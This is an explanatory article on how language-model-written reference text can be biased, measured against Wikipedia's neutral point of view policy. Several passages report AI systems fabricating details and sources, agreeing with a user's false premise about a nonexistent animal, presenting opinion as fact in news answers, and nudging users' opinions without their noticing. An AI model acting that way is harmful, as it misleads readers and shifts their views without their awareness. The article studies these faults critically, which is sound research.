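# Bias and non-neutral point of view in text written by language models

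## What a neutral reference text is, and how a language model writes one

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok run on such models, and many people consult them as they would an encyclopedia. The text these models write can be biased even when it sounds fair. It may leave out a view that many experts hold, state a disputed claim as fact, or accuse a living person of a crime that nobody has reported. These faults matter most in reference works, because readers go there for settled knowledge and seldom check it. Judging whether a text has these faults requires a standard of fairness, and the best-known standard for reference works comes from Wikipedia, the volunteer-written encyclopedia.

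### The neutral point of view

Wikipedia calls its standard the neutral point of view, or NPOV. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025) quotes the English edition's definition, which requires an article to cover "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias" every significant view that reliable sources have published on its topic. Johnson and colleagues found a version of the policy in 126 of the more than 300 language editions. Theirs is an insiders' account, since four of the five work at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia.

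The definition depends on reliable sources, meaning published sources with a record of checking facts. Wikipedia's editors decide which sources qualify, often case by case. An article's neutrality is measured against what those sources have published, not against public opinion or the midpoint between two camps. Johnson and colleagues write that NPOV calls for an impartial summary, which can have very partial content. If almost every serious historian condemns a ruler, a neutral article on that ruler will be mostly negative. In an ongoing controversy, editors should describe the dispute, including the criticism each side has drawn, without trying to resolve it.

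Wikipedia editors do not state opinions as facts. An article should not call someone "the greatest" in Wikipedia's own voice, but it may report that named critics think so. Editors call naming the holder of a view in the text attribution, and they also use it for contested claims, on which reliable sources seriously disagree. Stating a fact as an opinion is also a mistake. Johnson and colleagues give the example "Scientists believe that the Earth is round", which suggests doubt where there is none.

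Editors also prefer nonjudgmental words. *Mind Your POV* (Pavalanathan, Han and Eisenstein, 2018) reproduces a correction to a sentence about BL Republic. The editor removed the judgment but kept the facts by changing "dictated by" to "overseen by" and leaving the rest of the passage alone.

The last principle is that an article should indicate how much support each view has and give it space and prominence to match. Wikipedia calls this due weight. The belief that the Earth is flat has a long history and can have its own article, but it doesn't merit a paragraph in the article on the Earth. Jimmy Wales, who co-founded Wikipedia with Larry Sanger, proposed a rough test. A majority view should be easy to find in standard reference texts, and a significant minority view should have prominent adherents whom an editor can name. A view held by only a tiny minority should be left out, whether or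 not it is true, except perhaps in a side article.

Johnson and colleagues sort all of this under two headings, tone and due weight. They call due weight just as important as tone but often much harder to assess. A reader can see loaded words on the page, but to judge weight they have to know what the reliable sources contain, including whatever the article left out.

Editors distinguish a biased source, which presents one viewpoint, from an unreliable one, which gets facts wrong. A government's press office is biased but is still a good source for that government's position. An editor can write a neutral article from biased sources if the article covers the viewpoints in the right proportions and makes clear whose they are.

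The policy relies on editors with different leanings correcting one another, not on each editor being neutral. There is some evidence that this improves articles more than it changes how editors write. Pavalanathan and colleagues followed nearly 7,500 English Wikipedia articles on which editors had placed a notice disputing their neutrality. After the notice went up, the rate of biased words in an article fell significantly. But editors whose own sentences others had corrected kept using most kinds of biased language at about the same rate as before. The study counted words from fixed lists, so it measures tone and hardly measures the weight that articles give to different views.

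Larry Sanger, one of the standard's critics, argues in *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus* that a "consensus" which favours one side of a controversy, and which needs enforcing, is neither a consensus nor neutral. The written policy addresses this objection by placing neutrality above any agreement among editors. But those same editors decide which sources are reliable, and that decision determines how much weight each view gets. A reader who rejects their choice of sources will also reject the resulting proportions, however carefully the text is worded. The definition is still useful because it requires anyone complaining of bias to specify which view got too much or too little room, and where that view was published.

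### Two companion rules

NPOV presupposes that someone can find out what the sources contain. Two further policies see to that.

Verifiability means that readers can check a statement against a published source. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, editors may not add a statement until a reliable source has published it, even if they are certain it is true. Whoever adds or restores text has the burden of proof, and must cite a source that directly supports the statement as written, not just one on the same subject. Surprising or exceptional claims need several good sources, and editors must immediately remove poorly sourced contentious material about living people. Editors may not cite Wikipedia or sites that copy it as sources, because a claim could then end up supporting itself.

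A fact can pass this test and still not belong in the article. An article can be lopsided even if every statement in it is true and well sourced, so the policy refers editors back to due weight whenever sources disagree.

Wikipedia's no original research policy bars facts, allegations and ideas for which no reliable published source exists. It also bars the subtler practice of synthesis, which means joining published statements to imply a conclusion that no source has drawn. The policy gives an example about the United Nations, whose stated objective is to maintain international peace and security. Following that objective with "but since its creation there have been 160 wars" implies that the UN has failed, while following it with "and since its creation there have been only 160 wars" implies that it has done rather well. The implied judgment comes from the words "but" and "only", not from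 a source, even though an editor could cite sources for both halves of either sentence.

That example matters for what follows, because joining facts from many places into smooth sentences is exactly what a language model does.

### How a model produces an article

A language model's ability to write an article starts with pretraining. Developers collect a very large amount of text and feed it to a network containing billions of adjustable numbers. For each passage, the network assigns probabilities to what might come next, and the training program then adjusts the numbers so that what actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the network has learned grammar, many facts, and the styles of many kinds of writing, but it has no record of which documents it learned them from.

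A language model learns encyclopedic style from its training data. Johnson and colleagues describe Wikipedia as a near-ubiquitous source of that data for commercial models. The rest of the data is more mixed, and Wikipedia's information page on large language models lists fiction, low-effort forum posts and pages written to attract search engines. Developers filter out poor documents, but learning to predict text doesn't involve checking statements against sources, so a false sentence trains the network in the same way as a true one.

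In post-training, the next stage, people write sample answers for the model to imitate, and people or other models rate the model's own attempts. Further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. A careful rater may look up a claim, but the rater is checking practice answers, months before the model writes the article in question. The model retains habits from this training, such as using a measured tone, mentioning both sides, or supplying references, and it can supply references without having consulted them.

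Then someone writes a prompt, the text that the model receives when it is used. It usually combines the user's request with standing instructions from the company that runs the service. The prompt sets the topic and often the angle, and the model may accept that angle. Wikipedia's editors warn that models can comply even when the prompt is the opening of an article on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Nothing is checked at this step, though the prompt can instruct the model to check.

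Many systems add retrieval, in which a search program fetches documents and adds their text to the model's input, so that the model has sources to consult as it writes. The article then depends on what the search finds, which may be a scholarly review or material that somebody planted for models to pick up. Retrieval does not ensure that a document is reliable or that what the model writes agrees with it.

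A language model writes text one word or part of a word at a time. The model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next piece, the system picks one, usually with a little randomness, and the process repeats with that piece added to the text. The model produces dates, quotations and footnotes in the same way. If the documents it has been given or the patterns in its network strongly favor the right date, it will probably write that date. Otherwise, it may write a plausible one in the same confident prose. A specific claim or citation that a model produces without any basis is called a fabrication or, more often, a hallucination.

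Wikipedia's editors describe a case in which someone told Google's Gemini (version unspecified) that greater-toothed pademelons can be seen in wildlife preserves in Queensland. Pademelons are small marsupials, but there is no greater-toothed species. Gemini agreed that the animals lived there, and added that they were shy and nocturnal and that a visitor might hear them rustling in the bushes. The editors traced these details to an Australian Museum article about a different pademelon, so the whole answer was false even though much of it came from a real source. They also report that models sometimes invent sources, complete with title, author and web address.

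Checking a claim against its source is a separate, optional step in which a person or a model opens the cited document, finds the passage, and compares it with the sentence. Current systems that search and revise over many rounds can check a whole draft this way, but the model's judgement that a passage supports a sentence is itself generated text and can be wrong. A finished article looks much the same whether or not its claims were checked.

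Even a perfect check of this kind would cover only part of what NPOV requires, because it examines the draft one sentence at a time. It would miss a view that the draft never mentions, and it would pass an article that spends half its length on a minor dispute, as long as each sentence about the dispute is accurate. To catch those faults, the checker would have to survey the reliable sources on the whole topic and compare how much space they and the draft give to each view or dispute.

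### Grokipedia

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, launched on October 27, 2025, with its language model Grok as the main author. Musk offered it as a corrective to Wikipedia, which he considers "woke", but Paoli (2025) reported the day after the launch, in *Elon Musk’s ‘Grokipedia’ cites Wikipedia as a source*, that xAI draws on Wikipedia to make it. Some articles are near-verbatim copies, and Grok altered or wrote others. Readers can suggest changes, which Grok reviews, but the fact-checkers at PolitiFact (2025) noted that the site had no way to see what edits had been made. Many of its topics also have a Wikipedia article, so researchers can compare a model's version of a subject with one that volunteers wrote.

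### Neutral in tone, but perhaps not in substance

Wikipedia now bars editors from using models to write or rewrite articles. One reason, given on its information page on large language models, is that their output can be "neutral-seeming in tone, but not necessarily in substance". The page calls this concern especially salient for biographies of living people. Post-training can teach a model to sound even-handed in every article, but whether the substance is fair depends on the sources for each topic, and a model can write an article without consulting them.

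Suppose a model's article about a proposed dam is calm in tone and has a footnote after every sentence, but contains four faults. It states a contested claim as fact when it says the dam will end flooding in the valley, although hydrologists disagree about this in print. Attributing the claim would have fixed this. It omits the farmers who stand to lose their land, although regional newspapers have covered their objections for years. It gives undue weight to one engineer's theory that the dam will cause earthquakes, spending four paragraphs on it although specialists have examined and rejected it. If the article presented the theory as equal to the specialists' view, that would also be false balance. Finally, it says the mayor took a bribe from the contractor. This allegation is unsourced despite its footnote, which leads to an article about the mayor's election, and no reliable source has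 reported the bribe.

These are faults in a single text. A model that favoured the builders over the farmers in hundreds of articles about dams would have a slant, which takes a comparison of many texts to find. Some of these faults are easier for a reader to catch than others. A reader who checks the footnote will see that it does not support the claim about the bribe, but a reader who has never heard of the farmers has no reason to look for them.

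## Neutral wording and neutral content

The wording of the article about the dam was neutral because it used no loaded terms (words that convey a judgment as well as information), but the content was not, because it took the builders' side on whether the dam would end flooding.

### One claim in four versions

Suppose the dam's engineers have forecast an end to flooding, and other hydrologists have disputed the forecast in print. A writer could describe the situation in any of these ways.

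| Version | Sentence | Rule it breaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loaded and one-sided | "The visionary dam will finally rescue the valley from its ruinous floods." | Prefer nonjudgmental language; do not state contested claims as fact |
| Calm but one-sided | "The dam will end flooding in the valley." | Do not state contested claims as fact |
| Attributed | "The dam's engineers expect it to end flooding in the valley." | Represent every significant view |
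| Attributed, with the opposing view | "The dam's engineers expect it to end flooding in the valley. Hydrologists at two universities calculate that streams joining the river below the dam would still flood it." | None, if the two groups have similar standing |

An editor can turn the loaded sentence into the calm one without knowing anything about dams. Anyone who recognizes "visionary" and "rescue" as praise can delete them, and so can a program with a list of such words. Every further repair requires facts from outside the sentence: who made the forecast, that specialists dispute it, and what the others calculated. The calm sentence is worse in one respect, because readers can no longer tell from the wording that an enthusiast wrote it.

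Attributing the forecast to the engineers makes the sentence true even if the forecast turns out to be wrong. It also lets readers take into account the engineers' interest in seeing the dam built. But an article that attributed every claim to the engineers and quoted nobody else would still present only their side. Vague attribution can be worse than none, since "experts expect" makes the forecast seem to have the whole profession's support.

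Whether a sentence takes a side can also depend on the question it answers. For *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), researchers interviewed senior experts to work out editorial standards for neutral AI answers. The experts settled on a flowchart that sorts prompts by type before applying any standard to the answer. The best verdict an answer can receive is "approximate neutrality". By that reasoning, the attributed sentence is a fair reply to someone who asks what the engineers expect, but it is one-sided if the question is whether the valley will still flood. An encyclopedia's readers bring both questions, so its article has to answer both.

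Attributing a claim does harm when nobody seriously disputes it. If river gauges and the rescue service recorded a flood in 2019, "Residents say that the valley flooded in 2019" presents a fact as hearsay. The sentence is literally true and has no loaded words, but it helps anyone who wants people to forget the flood. A writer who attributes everything to be safe will often break Wikipedia's rule against stating facts as opinions, so someone still has to find out which claims reliable sources dispute.

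Software that scores text for positive or negative feeling is a poor guide even to tone. Johnson and colleagues point out that it doesn't usually distinguish a neutral account of someone's death from a charged account of something harmless. They think models trained on editors' neutrality corrections are well suited to judging tone within Wikipedia, but they would not use them to compare Wikipedia with other publications without further testing, because the scores may reflect differences in house style.

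### Praise in model prose

Wikipedia editors' complaints about the tone of model prose are mostly about praise. For *LLMs in Wikipedia*, Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025) interviewed 16 editors who had used language models, mainly ChatGPT, in their editing. One said that models tend to write phrases such as "it's one of the best" and "there are so many possibilities", and found "puffery peacock terms" in the output, especially when asking a model to write something from scratch. Peacock terms are Wikipedia's name for words that promote a subject without giving checkable information. Another editor found models more positive overall and described revising their output as neutralizing its tone.

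Experienced editors could do this revising, but newcomers often could not. An editor of 20 years' standing told Zhou and colleagues that a new user would "accept, accept, accept" a model's suggestions. One newcomer said they had read a model's draft several times but could not tell what to filter out until another editor pointed it out. Other editors criticized a third participant for "promotional and essay-like articles". A veteran with more than 83,000 edits received praise for a copyedit that was better than any the section's author had seen, and told the interviewers that ChatGPT had done it.

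Sixteen volunteers who already used models cannot show how common promotional prose is. Their accounts are also skewed toward faults that an editor can see at a glance. An editor can recognize "one of the best" as promotional without checking a source, but one who doesn't know the subject can miss a neutrally worded sentence that takes a side.

### Testing models on editors' corrections

Wikipedia keeps its old revisions, so researchers can see what editors changed to make articles more neutral. In 2020, Pryzant and colleagues used these revisions to build the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus. They crawled 423,823 revisions from 2004 to 2019, kept those in which the editor had given neutrality as the reason, and paired each biased sentence with its corrected version. The corpus covers only biased language, which makes it convenient for testing models because judging the wording requires no outside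 information. However, a test built on it cannot show whether a passage left out a view.

Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like an AI*, used the corpus to test whether models could apply the policy as editors do. They first tested detection by giving ChatGPT 3.5, Mistral-Medium and GPT-4 a sample of 300 edits, half from before an editor's correction and half from after, and asking whether each was biased or neutral. The prompt contained a minimal definition of neutrality, the text of Wikipedia's policy, or that text plus a description of the kinds of bias in the corpus. They tried each prompt with and without ten labelled examples.

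This produced 5,358 usable classifications. The models were right 58% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The best combination, GPT-4 with the policy text and no examples, reached about 64%. No model's accuracy differed significantly from one prompt to another.

The models also differed in the errors they made. ChatGPT 3.5 called 83% of the edits biased when given no examples, while Mistral-Medium tended to call them neutral. GPT-4 made both kinds of error about equally often. Since all three were given the same edits and prompts, Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that each model had learned a different standard of neutrality in training, and that prompting did not override it.

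The edits that the models judged correctly tended to contain an obviously loaded word, such as "brilliant" in a description of a character in a novel. Relying on such words misled the models when the writer was reporting someone else's opinion. One edit reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite for not supporting armed guards in schools. The writer had attributed the insult to the advertisement, as the policy requires, but the models still labeled the edit biased. GPT-4's explanation was that "hypocrite" was an opinion stated as a fact. A reader who judges by vocabulary will make the same mistake, and will also miss the bias in the calm sentence about the dam, which takes a side without using any loaded words.

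The task was hard, and people might not have done much better. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Recasens and colleagues in which crowdworkers identified the biased word in a Wikipedia sentence only 37% of the time. Each "right" answer in the corpus was one editor's judgment at one moment, made with access to the whole article, which the models didn't have.

### What the models changed

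Ashkinaze and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to neutralize 200 biased edits. In some runs it rewrote the text directly, and in others it critiqued the text before revising it. Half of the prompts also told it to change only what was necessary.

To score the 800 rewrites, Ashkinaze and colleagues compared the words GPT-4 removed with the words the Wikipedia editor had removed:

- Recall is the share of the editor's removed words that GPT-4 also removed. It averaged 79%.
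- Precision is the share of GPT-4's removed words that the editor had also removed. It averaged 37%.

If an editor deletes two words and the model deletes those two and three others, the model's recall is 100% and its precision is 40%. GPT-4 usually removed the words that the editor had removed, but it also removed others. Telling it to rewrite directly and change only what was necessary raised precision to 47% but lowered recall to 67%. When it critiqued the text first and had no such limit, recall was 89% and precision was 29%.

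GPT-4 also added text where editors cut it. Excluding common words such as "the", editors removed 2.4 words per edit on average and added 1.4, while GPT-4 removed 5.8 and added 8.0. Recall and precision do not count the added words, so they can hide a failure to make the text neutral. In one case, the editor deleted "noted" from a mention of the photographer Mathew Brady. GPT-4 also deleted it in one of its rewrites, but added that Brady was "widely recognized for his contributions to photography", which praised him as much as the original had.

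Some GPT-4 rewrites changed what the text claimed. One original said that people in Java "unfortunately" rarely use a certain language, especially because they think it is out of date. The editor removed "unfortunately". One GPT-4 version said "possibly because", which turned a stated reason into a guess, and another replaced the reason with "reflecting changes in linguistic preferences", which explains very little. Neither change removed a loaded word. Ashkinaze and colleagues don't think this was typical. They concluded from a small check that GPT-4 was adding unnecessary words but not new facts.

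In a few cases GPT-4 arguably did better than the editor. An article said that a clinic offering acupuncture and Chinese herbal medicine "can treat" many conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which sounds even more certain. GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one version and "provides services for" in another, improving the content as well as the tone by not asserting that the treatments work. Ashkinaze and colleagues also credit the models with removing "gimmick" from a passage about a wrestler. That example is weaker, because "gimmick" is the ordinary word among wrestling fans for a performer's character, and the version that replaced it with "persona" also praised his raps as "engaging".

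### Why readers preferred the rewrites

Ashkinaze and colleagues also tested which rewrites ordinary readers would prefer, giving 147 crowdworkers in the United States ten comparisons each. Each comparison showed the biased original and two unlabeled corrections, one by a Wikipedia editor and one by GPT-4. Participants picked GPT-4's version as the more neutral about 70% of the time. In a follow-up pilot that allowed ties, participants rated 21% of the pairs as comparable, but still chose GPT-4's version more often than the editor's in the rest.

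The preference seems real, but it doesn't show that GPT-4's content was more neutral. The participants had no article or sources, so they were judging how neutral each rewrite sounded. Given the sentences about the dam, they could have told the loaded version from the calm one, but they could not have known that hydrologists disputed the forecast.

GPT-4 also tidied grammar and style, and participants found its versions more fluent in 65% of comparisons when it rewrote directly and 57% when it wrote a critique first. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that these extra changes affected the neutrality ratings. They add that post-training favors text that people like, so it is not surprising that participants liked GPT-4's versions. The participants were also not experts in the neutrality policy. After an introduction to neutral language, they typically got two of three practice questions right.

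### Newer models

GPT-4 and the other two models date from early 2024 or before, and models have improved a lot since, so the 64% doesn't show how well a 2026 model would do. Nobody seems to have published the same detection test on models from 2025 or 2026. Work such as *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) does use newer models to rate whole articles for neutrality, but that raises a separate problem, since the models doing the rating have biases too.

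There is better evidence that models can learn to make fewer changes. For *WETBench*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2025) collected a new set of neutrality corrections and found that, on average, editors had deleted only 14% of the words in an English sentence and added 7%. They then had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, neutralize the biased originals. Its rewrites scored 0.35 for overlap with the editors' versions, where 1 is a perfect match, when the prompt contained only the request, and 0.56 when it also included four examples of editors' corrections. A program trained to recognize neutral style classified about 90% of the rewrites as neutral in both cases, so the heavier rewriting produced no extra neutrality that the program could detect.

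Even a perfect score on this task would show only that the tone was neutral. The longer prompt in *TSM-Bench* (2026), which extends this work, quotes Wikipedia's requirement to include all verifiable points of view that have enough weight. But the model receives only a sentence or paragraph to edit, and Quaremba and colleagues also required the output to be no longer than the editor's version. A model given the attributed sentence about the dam would not have had the hydrologists' calculations or enough room to add them.

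### Opinion presented as fact in answers about the news

A calmly worded sentence can still take a side, and a checker has to compare it with its source to find out. Journalists did this on a large scale for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its reporting where possible, and the broadcasters' journalists rated 2,709 answers.

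Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, most often with sourcing. The journalists found a significant failure to separate opinion from fact in 6% of answers, and this rate differed little between the four assistants. The 6% is an average over all the questions, some of which leave little room for opinion, such as how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup. The EBU did not publish this rate for each question. But excluding sourcing problems, 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" had a significant problem, compared with 9% for the World Cup question.

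A check for loaded words would not flag several of the examples. When Radio-Canada asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot gave the White House's explanation as fact, although several economists had refuted it. When Czech Radio asked what NATO does, Copilot replied that membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history". The claim came from an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra, but Copilot did not say that it was his opinion.

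The assistants also attributed opinions to the wrong people. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with his economy minister's views on the Ukraine minerals deal. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Orbán's critics, although SVT had only reported on him. A reader would take such a sentence for careful attribution and be misinformed about both the debate and the broadcaster.

The journalists separately checked whether the assistants had added words of judgment to a broadcaster's reporting. They found significant cases in 6% of the answers that drew on such reporting, and in 11% of Gemini's. ChatGPT, for instance, called Trump's tariff methods "simplistic, even flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF as the source, but RTBF had used neither word.

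The broadcasters have a stake in how assistants treat their work, and they did not rate human-written summaries for comparison. The rate for opinion presented as fact ranged from 1% to 17% across broadcasters, and the EBU expects that some of this variation arose because journalists applied the scale differently. The examples are more reliable than the percentages because the journalists compared each answer with what its source had published.

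The figures are also getting old. The BBC published a smaller study in February 2025, and its head of generative AI, Peter Archer, later told Borchardt (2025) that the assistants' errors included "the conflation of opinion and fact". Between the two rounds, the share of answers to the BBC with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but no third round seems to have followed. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 results.

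Few readers could repeat the journalists' work, because checking a single answer sometimes took several hours. BBC research released with the audit found that just over a third of British adults completely trust AI to summarize information accurately.

### Whether people notice a slant

Experiments on writing assistants suggest that a slanted model can influence people who aren't looking for a slant. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue one side. Their posts moved toward the assistant's side, according to independent judges, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Most participants did not notice the assistant's bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI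 help can shift your opinions* (2023).

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two further preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants in total. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Participants' attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position, and most were unaware of its influence. Telling them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift (Digital Watch, *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*).

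These results do not carry over directly to encyclopedia readers. The researchers deliberately slanted the assistants, so the experiments show what a slant can do but don't measure how often ordinary models have one. The participants were also writing, which seems to matter, since Digital Watch reports that the suggestions influenced people more than ready-made arguments did. A finished article is closer to a ready-made argument, so it may influence each reader less, though it can reach many more people.

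The experiments more closely match the situation of an editor who drafts an article with a model's help. Such an editor may remove every peacock term and still end up closer to the model's position. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation, though its evidence is not strictly causal. People writing with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they were choosing from the ideas it suggested.

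## Omitted viewpoints

People who write by choosing among a model's suggestions cannot choose an idea the model never suggests. Readers of a finished article have the same problem, because nothing in the text shows that a view is missing.

A text omits a view if it has room for the view but leaves it out, even though the view is relevant to the question and significant in reliable sources. The article about the dam omitted the farmers' objections, which were well reported and bear on whether the valley should have a dam. The article could have covered them in the space it gave to a rejected earthquake theory.

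Some similar cases don't meet the definition. A two-sentence entry that gives the dam's height and location is merely brief. Brevity would not excuse an entry that used both sentences for the builders' case, since it had room for a sentence from each side. A model that refuses to discuss the dam also withholds views, but readers can see the refusal and look elsewhere. Dropping the earthquake theory would not be a fault, because due weight doesn't require including fringe views.

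### What to compare a text with

To find an omission, someone has to list the significant views from other sources and check the text against the list. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on making models reflect many people's values, pairs two measures for this:

- Coverage is the share of the views on the list that the text contains.
- Validity is the share of the views in the text that are on the list.

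If the sources contain five views on a dam, and an article includes three of them plus one that the model invented, its coverage is 60% (three of the five views in the sources) and its validity is 75% (three of the four views in the article). If coverage were the only measure, a model could score well by listing every position it could generate.

Both numbers depend on who drew up the list. Wikipedia's standard calls for a list based on reliable sources. Researchers have instead mostly used surveys and online discussions, which show what people believe but not what specialists have published.

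### Positions that models will argue for

In political theory, the Overton window is the range of ideas that people consider acceptable to express in public. In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) mapped a similar window for each of 27 language models. They used the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions that places people on two axes, economic left to right and authoritarian to libertarian.

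Models are more likely to comply with a request for an essay than to answer such questions directly, so Azzopardi and Moshfeghi had each model write a short essay on every proposition. GPT-3.5 Turbo then rated how far each essay agreed with the proposition. The researchers repeated this with each model playing eight extreme characters, such as an economically left-wing authoritarian. The ratings placed each character on the map, and the area these positions marked out was the model's window.

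The windows ranged from 0.3% of the map for Claude 2.1 to 67.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and only eight models had windows that covered more than half of it. Even when told to, most models would not argue for strongly authoritarian positions, or for positions that were both economically right-wing and socially liberal.

A model with a wide window can still leave views out of ordinary answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the widest window, but its essays were clearly left-wing and liberal when it had no character to play. A narrow window doesn't prove omission either, because a model that won't write as an authoritarian might still describe authoritarian arguments accurately in an article about them. The study did not test this, and it could not distinguish a model that refused a position from one that was bad at arguing for it.

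The ratings seem sound, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's matched the researchers' own on 90% of 248 essays. But Azzopardi and Moshfeghi acknowledge that more sampling would have shown how much the windows vary, and that they did not examine which propositions produced the resistance.

### How many views an answer contains

Other researchers have tested what a model includes in a single response when it isn't told which side to take. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls a response "Overton-pluralistic" if it includes every reasonable answer to the question. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. This standard is looser than Wikipedia's rule, because a popular belief can qualify without support in reliable sources.

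Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned this idea into a score. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States and gave each three questions from a set of 60. Fifteen were political, and the rest were about values, such as whether piracy is theft. Participants wrote their own view, rated how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. A program then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5.

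The models covered between 35% and 41% of the viewpoints on average, after adjustment for question difficulty. DeepSeek V3 covered the most and Gemma 3 27B the least. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that even the eight answers combined covered only 69% of the viewpoints.

These figures probably overstate how much the models omitted, partly because many of the viewpoints were held by very few people. About 60 people answered each question, and on gay conversion therapy the program sorted them into 13 groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two groups, which together contained 82% of the participants. That left about eleven people for the other eleven groups, so most or all of those groups had only one member. Claude's coverage was 15% if every group counts equally, but 82% if groups are weighted by size. Across all the questions, weighting by size raised average coverage from 39% to 48%.

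The other reason is that participants rated how well an answer represented them, and an answer can mention a view without satisfying the people who hold it. On gun control, OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of six viewpoints, and the other seven models covered none. Those seven answers may well have described both sides, but no group gave any of them an average rating of 4. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in a similar test with an AI judge, which often favored an answer that took one stance over one that presented several. The researchers changed the judge's instructions to ask whether the answer contained at least one clear perspective matching the participant's, which is closer to a test for omission.

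Some evidence suggests that neutral-seeming answers cover fewer views. For seven of the models, Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared coverage on the political questions with scores from another study, in which people judged whether answers leaned toward a party. The models that seemed more neutral tended to have lower coverage, with a correlation of −0.41. Bland answers that avoid every strong position could produce this result. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) treats the finding as proof that covering many views is different from sounding centrist. The two are different by definition, but a correlation of this size among seven models could easily be chance.

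The newest models Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested were GPT-5.1, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from 2025. An AI judge estimated their coverage of the political questions at 33%, 35% and 19%. On the same questions, that judge had rated Claude 3.7 Sonnet ten percentage points higher than human raters did, so differences of that size between models may not be real.

In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) collected views from about 1,200 Reddit threads. They split the comments into single claims, grouped similar claims, and checked which groups a model's answer covered. Coverage fell when the prompt revealed the user's beliefs. A peer reviewer objected that the method mostly treats a view from a few comments like a much more popular one, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male. Mundada and colleagues agreed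 to present their results as specific to Reddit.

Using models to count viewpoints adds another source of error. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that models overestimate how many distinct views a text contains. A model that counts two phrasings of the same argument as two views could rate a one-sided article as varied.

None of these scores has an obvious passing grade, because a careful human writer's answer would not satisfy every group either. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes a fairer design, in which Majer and colleagues compared what models wrote about books with equally large samples of human reviews. A similar human baseline would show how much of the missing 60% is due to the models.

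### Views that drop out of summaries

A model that writes an article from retrieved documents has to condense them, and it may leave out some views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 Americans' opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI is changing their lives. Participants also said whether their opinion differed from most people's. Models then summarized each set of opinions, and a program trained on human ratings scored how well the summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

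Every model represented the self-described minority less well. The gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs but only about 0.02 for AI. Opinions that software picked out as having unusual content showed average gaps of 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. For opinions picked at random, the gap was at most 0.002, so the effect is real, though small.

Not every omission is a fault. One of the unusual opinions came from someone who uses AI to help ferment kombucha, and a fair summary of 1,000 opinions could leave that out. The software selected opinions for rarity, which is a poor guide to significance. People's own sense of being in a minority was not much better, since some of them held quite common views. Fewer than 10% of the opinions in either minority set were in both. The scoring program's ratings also correlated only moderately with people's, at about 0.48, although the best general-purpose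 model managed only about 0.20.

Language models omit some viewpoints partly because those viewpoints appear less often in the sources. According to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), many summarization systems favor whatever appears most often, and they can blend distinct opinions into one overall sentiment. This is risky for an encyclopedia, because twenty websites may repeat a press release from a project's builders while hydrologists publish one paper. Training can also make a model favor majority framings. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) tested one remedy, which is to give the model only a small, representative sample of the opinions. The resulting summaries reflected the range of opinion better than standard ones. But a sample that matches the documents will also overrepresent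 the press release, so someone still has to judge the sources.

### The Wiki Live Challenge

In *Wiki Live Challenge*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared whole AI-written articles with Wikipedia's. They tested deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and then write a long report. The agents wrote articles on 100 subjects whose Wikipedia articles were new in 2025 and had earned "Good Article" status, which requires a review by another editor. The researchers told the agents not to consult Wikipedia.

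To measure coverage, a model extracted facts from each Wikipedia article. For every fact, a program found the ten most relevant statements in the agent's article, and a model judged whether those statements conveyed the fact. The best system, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, covered 30.76% of the facts.

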